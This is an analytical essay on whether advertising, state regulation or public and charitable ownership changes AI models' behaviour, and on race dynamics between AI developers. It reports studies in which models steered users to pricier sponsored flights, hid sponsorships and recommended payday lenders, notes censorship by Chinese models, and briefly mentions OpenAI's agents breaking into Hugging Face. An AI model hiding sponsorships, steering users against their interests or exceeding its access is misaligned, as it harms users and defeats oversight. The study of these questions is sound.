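OpenAI's commercial interest became more direct in 2026. On January 16 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users, so this was at most about $1 a year per user. OpenAI expected to lose far more than $1 billion in 2026, which gives it a strong reason to sell more advertising. By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT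 Ads to 26 More Countries*.

OpenAI's main safeguard is a rule it calls answer independence. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that advertisements will not influence answers and will appear separately, with a label. At launch, it also kept them away from health and politics and from users it believed to be under 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply, while another uses the conversation to search for suitable advertisements, with the help of its own language model. By OpenAI's account, the advertisement doesn't affect the reply.

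The best outside data come from the marketing firm SE Ranking, whose *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* recorded the answers to 50,006 shopping and business prompts in the US. When an ad appeared, ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. Search Engine Land inferred that buying an ad doesn't seem to make ChatGPT much more likely to feature the brand.

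The figures are consistent with OpenAI's promise but don't prove it, because they don't show how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't bought advertisements. They also don't show that Google favours its advertisers. About 14% of ChatGPT's advertisements had nothing to do with the prompt, and a company that sells something unrelated to the prompt is unlikely to appear in the answer. If Google matches advertisements to questions better, its overlap would be higher even if advertising had no influence on its answers.

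Even with answer independence, advertising could change ChatGPT's behavior more slowly. OpenAI could keep advertisers out of every answer and still train ChatGPT to hold people's attention, because longer conversations have room for more advertisements. *Advertising Will Change AI*, by dfewer, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, and the one with the real money, so the developer begins to shape its users for advertisers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, asks how users could trust a model tuned for advertising revenue. Neither source has evidence that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders couldn't easily find out because they can't see its reward signals.

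Any such effect would fall mostly on people who don't pay. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that a study using 91 simulated accounts found lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

A developer that keeps advertisements separate from answers could stop doing so. *AdSteer* (November 2026) presents a method for working a sponsor into the reply itself. When a user asked about herbal supplements for bloating, the sponsored product appeared as one item in an apparently impartial list. Older methods added a promotional sentence that a reader could recognise as advertising.

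### Chatbots told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models would favour sponsors when booking flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged each model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. In the first experiment, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

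In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a non-sponsoring airline, and the researchers checked whether models that mentioned the sponsored alternative disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from a model instructed to promote payday lenders where necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of user and ways of running the model.

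| Model and developer | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising the sponsor's flight | Suggested a payday lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next (Alibaba) | 70% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 81–99% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

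All five developers are companies, yet their models behaved very differently, and the results in this table could not have been predicted just from how each developer earned its money. Google earns most of its money from advertising, but its model resisted the sponsor more often than OpenAI's did. Claude was the best at protecting users from the expensive flight and the loans, but the worst at telling them about the sponsorship.

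Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the results to an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

The log-odds are a way of expressing a probability, α is the model's starting preference, and β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the user's loss and the company's gain. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the middle term is 0.7β for someone with $1,000 and 0.007β for someone with $100,000. Most models became less likely to recommend the flight as the user's loss grew. They responded less consistently to a larger commission, so they were not simply maximizing the company's earnings. But some already recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly increase the rate.

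Telling a model whose interests to put first usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more after being told to consider only the customer.

A replication in May, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), used mostly newer models with open weights. Ten such models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The average fell to 1% if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is easy, but a user has to suspect a problem to think of it.

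The ten models also suggested payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. A computer counted these suggestions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against payday loans would be counted too. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish that. Even if all 30 were counted correctly, the true error could be close to 10%, though the rate of payday loan suggestions would still be very high.

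Both studies measure how a model treats a user when a business gives it a reason to act against the user's interests. Neither shows that the developer's own shareholders wanted the result, and neither tested Apertus or any other publicly funded model.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

State influence is easier to detect, because China has written its demands down. Since August 2023, its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard published the next year, developers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. This refusal target works much like a commercial product measure, except that a regulator sets it.

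In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less and made more factual errors. The gap also appeared when the questions were asked in English, so training on censored Chinese text probably doesn't explain all of it.

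The US Commerce Department's AI testers reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The department has an interest in making Chinese AI look bad, but its finding agrees with the academic one.

In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1, DeepSeek's open-weight model, that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored subjects. By Perplexity's own tests, the new version discussed those subjects, and its reasoning was about as good as before. The two versions were the same size and shared nearly all of their training, so the difference in their answers came from what each company did at the end of training.

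These tests are stronger evidence of influence than anything on the commercial side, but the influence came through law rather than funding. A private hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, and Baidu's shares trade in New York. China did not need to own either company to change what their models would discuss. The results therefore support the worry that governments will interfere with models' answers, but give little reason to think that public funding enables it. A comparable test of Apertus would include questions about matters that embarrass the Swiss state, such as its wartime purchases of gold from Nazi Germany, and compare the answers with those of private models.

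### What the published rules promise

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution, and the Apertus team's Swiss AI Charter. The table uses the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apertus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose interests come first? | OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of businesses that build on the model, which outrank the user's | Safety and ethics come before helpfulness; businesses can restrict Claude but not turn it against users | Constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building guide answers on sensitive topics |
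| What does the model refuse? | Severe harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and less serious ones depending on context | A short list of absolute prohibitions, with judgement for the rest | Harmful requests, although anyone can download the model and retrain it |
| How does it treat the developer's interests? | It may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own | It may consider harm that its conduct would do to Anthropic, but otherwise gives the company no special weight | The makers sell no advertising; the interest to watch is the Swiss state's |

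The two companies' written rules are stricter about company profits than a cynic would expect. Anthropic's exception could be abused, since almost any criticism of a company harms it somewhat, but under the constitution Claude should also help with a critical news story about Anthropic as it would with any other.

Written rules don't reveal much about training. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, already discouraged flattery when the company released the flattering update. But outsiders can still use the rules to test whether a model breaks a specific commitment, rather than complain vaguely about its character.

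### Why comparing developers proves little

Suppose someone ran the flight experiment on Apertus and found that it favoured the sponsor only 20% of the time. Public funding might be the reason, but Apertus is also smaller and older than the leading commercial models and follows instructions less well, so it might have ignored the request. Phi-4-mini might have scored 17% for the same reason. Apertus's result could also differ because its team has worked with different people and had far less customer feedback than a company would.

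Collecting a thousand answers from each model would measure the models precisely, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because ownership varies by developer and very few developers are public. With one public developer and six companies, anything unusual about the Swiss team would look like an effect of public money.

Models also behave differently when their money comes from much the same source. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results for product advice in September. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the search summaries. OpenAI and Google both sell advertising around AI answers, and Google makes both Gemini and the search summaries.

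### How to run a fair test

OpenAI lets users on the free plan turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day, which makes a simple experiment possible. A researcher could create many free accounts, turn off advertisements in a random half of them, and ask every account the same questions. Because the split would be random, any lasting difference in how often the answers praised advertisers would be strong evidence against answer independence, the principle that advertisements do not influence answers.

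The test would need a lot of answers. To detect a rise from 4% to 5% in how often ChatGPT names an advertiser, each group needs roughly

16 × 0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,900 answers

by a standard rule of thumb that gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. SE Ranking collected over three times the combined total. The researcher would have to use the ordinary website, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and its interface for programmers shared only 12% of their cited web domains when given the same question. Recommendations also changed when they repeated a question, so a single answer to each proves little.

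This experiment would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone, because accounts without advertisements would get it too. To find that, researchers would have to follow one developer through a change of funding and compare it with another whose funding stayed the same:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

*A* is the rate of some behaviour at the developer that changed, *B* is the rate at the one that didn't, and the numbers mark before and after. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising, so it could be the comparison developer for OpenAI. If flattering answers rose from 10% to 16% in ChatGPT and from 10% to 14% in Claude, the estimated effect of advertising would be two percentage points. The estimate assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without advertising, which is a strong assumption because the companies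 release new models every few months. Several such comparisons, at different developers and dates, would be more convincing than one.

Researchers also have to keep the "before" answers, because companies retire or alter old models. Maier and colleagues got a rate of 45% from GPT-4o where the original study implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. They also found that the published method left out three details, each of which could shift a result by tens of percentage points. Anyone who starts such a study should save the full answers and publish the code that scores them.

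Researchers have perhaps a year to record how OpenAI's models behave under private investors, so that they can compare this with the models' behavior after the company's expected stock market listing. They can already make a smaller comparison between Proton's assistant Lumo and Current AI's Alpha Chat, which both use the Apertus model. Proton is a company and Current AI is an international partnership, so researchers could look for differences that the underlying model doesn't explain.

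## Whether non-commercial goals survive competition

If a charity bought OpenAI and told its researchers to take as long as they needed over safety, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX would keep releasing new models every few months. Customers and ambitious researchers would move to those companies, and the charity might soon own a developer with strong safety practices but few users. To prevent this, it would have to work at roughly the old speed. If this is right, competitors set the pace of AI, and it hardly matters who owns each developer.

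The argument holds only if caution slows developers, falling behind is ruinous, commercial success is the only way to pay for frontier AI, and competitors cannot agree to slow down.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the first two claims into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

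Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

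*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If both teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, they choose complete safety. With five teams and full enmity, each chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. A new public developer that raced like the others could therefore increase the risk of disaster by adding a team.

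### When one team minds less about losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but a non-commercial owner can be modeled as a team with less. The table extends their two-team case to a race between a company with an enmity of 1 and a charity with an enmity of 0. When μ is only 0.1, the teams differ little in ability, so the team that cuts more corners on safety usually wins.

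| μ | Teams | Safety levels | Charity's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two companies | 0.50 each | – | 50% |
| 1 | Company and charity | Company 0.82, charity 1 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.1 | Two companies | 0.05 each | – | 95% |
| 0.1 | Company and charity | Company 0.12, charity 0.15 | 22% | 88% |
| 0.1 | Company and a charity that has bound itself to complete safety | Company 0.91, charity 1 | Under 1% | 9% |

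When μ is 1, the charity loses two races in three, but the risk of disaster still falls by about three-quarters. Most of the improvement comes from the company, which needs to cut fewer corners to beat an opponent that cuts none.

When μ is 0.1, the charity lowers its safety level to 0.15, although it doesn't mind losing in itself. It does this because it is still the safer of the two teams and would rather win than let a more reckless team win. Safety-minded developers give a similar reason for staying at the frontier. The charity does far more good if it commits to complete safety beforehand and the company believes it. The company then chooses a safety level of 0.91, because it no longer has to compete with a team that is sacrificing safety to win.

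That last result disappears if a second company joins. The two companies race each other and both choose 0.05, with or without the charity's promise. This is closer to the real industry, which has at least five large American developers as well as the Chinese ones. One careful owner among so many would probably just lose the race.

If everyone instead knows how capable each team is, the leader only has to be fast enough that the runner-up decides not to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up could win by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity towards the leader. It therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 against a runner-up with full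 enmity, but up to 0.8 against one with an enmity of 0.25. The leader's own enmity makes no difference. So a patient owner may do more good at the second-place company than at the leader, if the leader knows the owner is patient.

Non-commercial owners aren't always patient in this sense. Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to mind if Google succeeds, but OpenAI's Foundation has a stake of about $190 billion that would lose value. A government that regards AI as a weapon may be more hostile to a foreign developer than any shareholder is. A mission can also lead to hostility. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". By contrast, a pension fund with shares in Google, SpaceX and Anthropic has little reason to care which of them wins.

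### How strong the pressure is

The model has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release a system, see what competitors do and try again. Short delays have not been ruinous so far. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, but Mowshowitz put its revenue growth over the next three months at 45%. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, and he still thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter. These interruptions lasted days or weeks, so they are poor evidence of how a developer would fare if it chose to run six months late.

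Experiments suggest that a cautious temperament is not enough to resist competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it also built up a risk to the person who chose it. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People's attitudes to risk helped to explain unsafe behaviour, but so did early momentum, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind. The participants were not running companies, and a real disaster could also harm people who had chosen safe development.

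A shared danger could also restrain developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The paper itself divides the obstacle to slowing down into impatience, disregard for harm to others, and competition. An owner who is patient and cares about strangers could reduce the first two, but competition remains an obstacle as long as that owner wants to win.

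*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing benefits the racer. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that when one side decides to race, the other becomes more likely to race too. If so, a developer that races because it believes it has no choice may be creating some of the pressure it is responding to.

Competition can even spread good practices. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the policy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He obviously benefits if people believe this, and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce. It probably works better for policies that researchers like, such as publishing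 safety research, than for a long delay that would also hold up their own work.

### The bills a new owner would inherit

A developer has to order computing years before it knows whether customers will pay for it. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That implies an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Some contracts may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

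Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales after fees. That would pay the company's bills for about 17 months. A charity that took over the company would inherit the same contracts, and it would need revenue to grow just as the present owners do.

But Anthropic has more room for caution than these figures suggest. With the $131 billion it already had, it would have almost $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so a safety delay that cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue would come to about $3.4 billion, or 1.4% of that cash. Anthropic could afford several such delays, but stopping growth for three years would be much harder, whoever owned it.

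### What charities and governments spend

The table compares Anthropic's costs with some of the largest non-commercial budgets. Amounts are approximate, and multi-year plans appear as yearly averages. The figures for the Gates Foundation and Wellcome cover all their work, which is mostly in health and science.

| Budget | Billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's commitments, October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 |
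| Anthropic's commitments, October 2027 to December 2030 | 117 |
| Gates Foundation, 2026 | 9 |
| Wellcome, a British medical charity, 2022–32 | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation, first year of its March 2026 plan | At least 1 |
| South Korea, government AI budget for 2026 | 7 |
| European Union, €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, if spread over five years | 5 |
| United States, research computing plan that a task force recommended in 2023 | 0.4 |
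| Canada, public AI computing strategy of 2024 | 0.3 |
| India, national AI programme of 2024 | 0.2 |

The foundation and government rows total about $25 billion, roughly a third of what Anthropic owes in the first year. The European fund also relies on private investors. If the Gates Foundation spent its whole endowment of around $80 billion on Anthropic's bills, the money would run out early in the second year.

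A large government could afford the average of $117 billion a year, which is less than 2% of US government spending, though several times the yearly budget of most US science agencies. The comparison also makes public AI look poorer than it is, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. Training one model costs far less. Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million to train, so South Korea's AI budget for one year could have paid for 14 such models. Newer models probably cost more, and a developer also has to pay for failed experiments.

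The biggest new source of charitable money in AI is Anthropic itself. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company's Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and company matches could total $156 billion. That would cover only 16 months of Anthropic's later bills. Most of the money depends on Anthropic's share price, so charities expecting it would lose a lot of it if the company fell behind.

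### Staying a year behind

A non-commercial developer could avoid most of these costs by building good models some months after the leaders. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

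If an answer costs $1 today, then after *t* months an equally good one should cost

$1 × 13^(−*t*/12)

AI work that costs a dollar today would cost 28 cents after six months, 8 cents after a year and about half a cent after two. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of answering a difficult science question with 75% accuracy, which cost 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents.

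These figures help a follower less than they seem to, because a follower still has to train its own model or adapt an open one. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch measured the cost of running models. The leaders' prices are falling too, and the economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are therefore less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear. A public laboratory that matches last year's best model also has to compete with this year's small, cheap one. For example, the Zurich chatbot runs on OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model, not on Apertus.

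Users who want the newest abilities may save nothing. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices from across the market and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year, or roughly twofold. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write much longer reasoning before they answer. Zhu's figure is the better guide to what most customers pay, while Epoch's 13-fold figure better fits a follower whose users are happy with last year's abilities.

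Many of the aims of public and cooperative AI don't require the newest model. A developer a year behind can translate government documents privately, support Romansh, refuse advertising, publish its training data and give students a cheap assistant. It can also study why models deceive or flatter people, though it will encounter the newest kinds of failure later than the leader does. A developer far behind also puts little pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety, which is an advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

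Other aims depend on being at or near the frontier. A follower can't hold back a dangerous ability that someone else has already released. A government that uses AI to find flaws in its own software needs a model at least as good as the attackers'. A fund that wants to share out AI's profits has to own the companies that earn them, and those will probably be the leaders. Amodei also thinks the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which has more power to get others to follow.

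Being late may also become a bigger disadvantage. Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, depends on AI that builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve this. If AI speeds up AI research, a year's delay will leave a company much further behind the leader than it does now.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

A developer could also try to end the race by agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expresses concern about a late race to AGI that leaves no time for precautions. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

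In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful competitor. If OpenAI were second, a leader that believed the promise could take all the time it needed. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor shares its values and is close enough to AGI. In a tight race, it can always conclude that it is ahead or that the other company is careless. Altman has forecast that OpenAI will reach AGI by the end of 2026, which would leave little time for anyone else to get there first.

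Keeping the promise would also cost much more now that OpenAI has outside shareholders. If OpenAI stopped competing, they and the Foundation could lose most of the value of their stakes. The charter is a statement of principles, so Google or Anthropic would have little chance of enforcing it in court. A contract could make the promise more credible by specifying an independent judge, a measurable trigger and the help OpenAI would have to give, such as computing power or staff.

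### Anthropic's offer to slow down with others

Anthropic takes a different position. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well. Anthropic committed to only the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The second step, limiting the rate of progress, would need all frontier developers in democratic countries to take part, and the third would also need authoritarian governments.

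Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It has a fair excuse, since in the race model a promise by one team does nothing while two others keep racing. But a company that agrees everyone should slow down gives up nothing until everyone does. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. Trent suspects that slowing the frontier would mainly protect the companies already there.

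The evaluators are a more substantial commitment, because Anthropic has to let outsiders see its failures whether or not others do the same. They could also make a later agreement easier to check. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, but in a model where teams cannot make agreements. In their two-team race with full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's capabilities. Evaluators might avoid this danger by confirming that each company is respecting a limit without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

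In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and said that Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps. He still rejected a complete stop as impossible and undesirable. By December OpenAI also wanted a slower pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Whether other owners would find it easier to agree

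An owner with no claim on profits has less to lose from an agreement to slow down. If a one-year slowdown cut the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic by a fifth, OpenAI's Foundation would lose nearly $40 billion, while Anthropic's trust would lose nothing. The trustees could elect directors who favoured the agreement, though the founders and staff might be able to overrule them.

Competition law applies to charities too, so charitable ownership would not exempt AI developers from it. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", because that law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. From the late 1950s, the eight Ivy League universities and MIT agreed not to outbid one another with scholarships, so that the money would go to students who needed it. The US Justice Department sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, while MIT fought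 the case and won a fuller hearing of its reasons for the agreement. Congress later exempted some agreements of this kind, but let the exemption lapse in 2022. AI developers with good motives would probably need their own exemption.

Governments have the clearest legal power to make such agreements. US antitrust law does not apply to the federal government itself, and governments can sign treaties, which companies cannot. But governments may trust each other least. A secret government laboratory is harder to inspect than Anthropic, and a president who slowed its work could be accused of letting China win.

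Founder control shuts out mission-driven shareholders, but it could make an agreement between developers simpler, because Page and Brin could commit Google, Zuckerberg could commit Meta and Musk could commit SpaceX. If those four people did not join, an agreement between OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust would leave at least three other developers racing.
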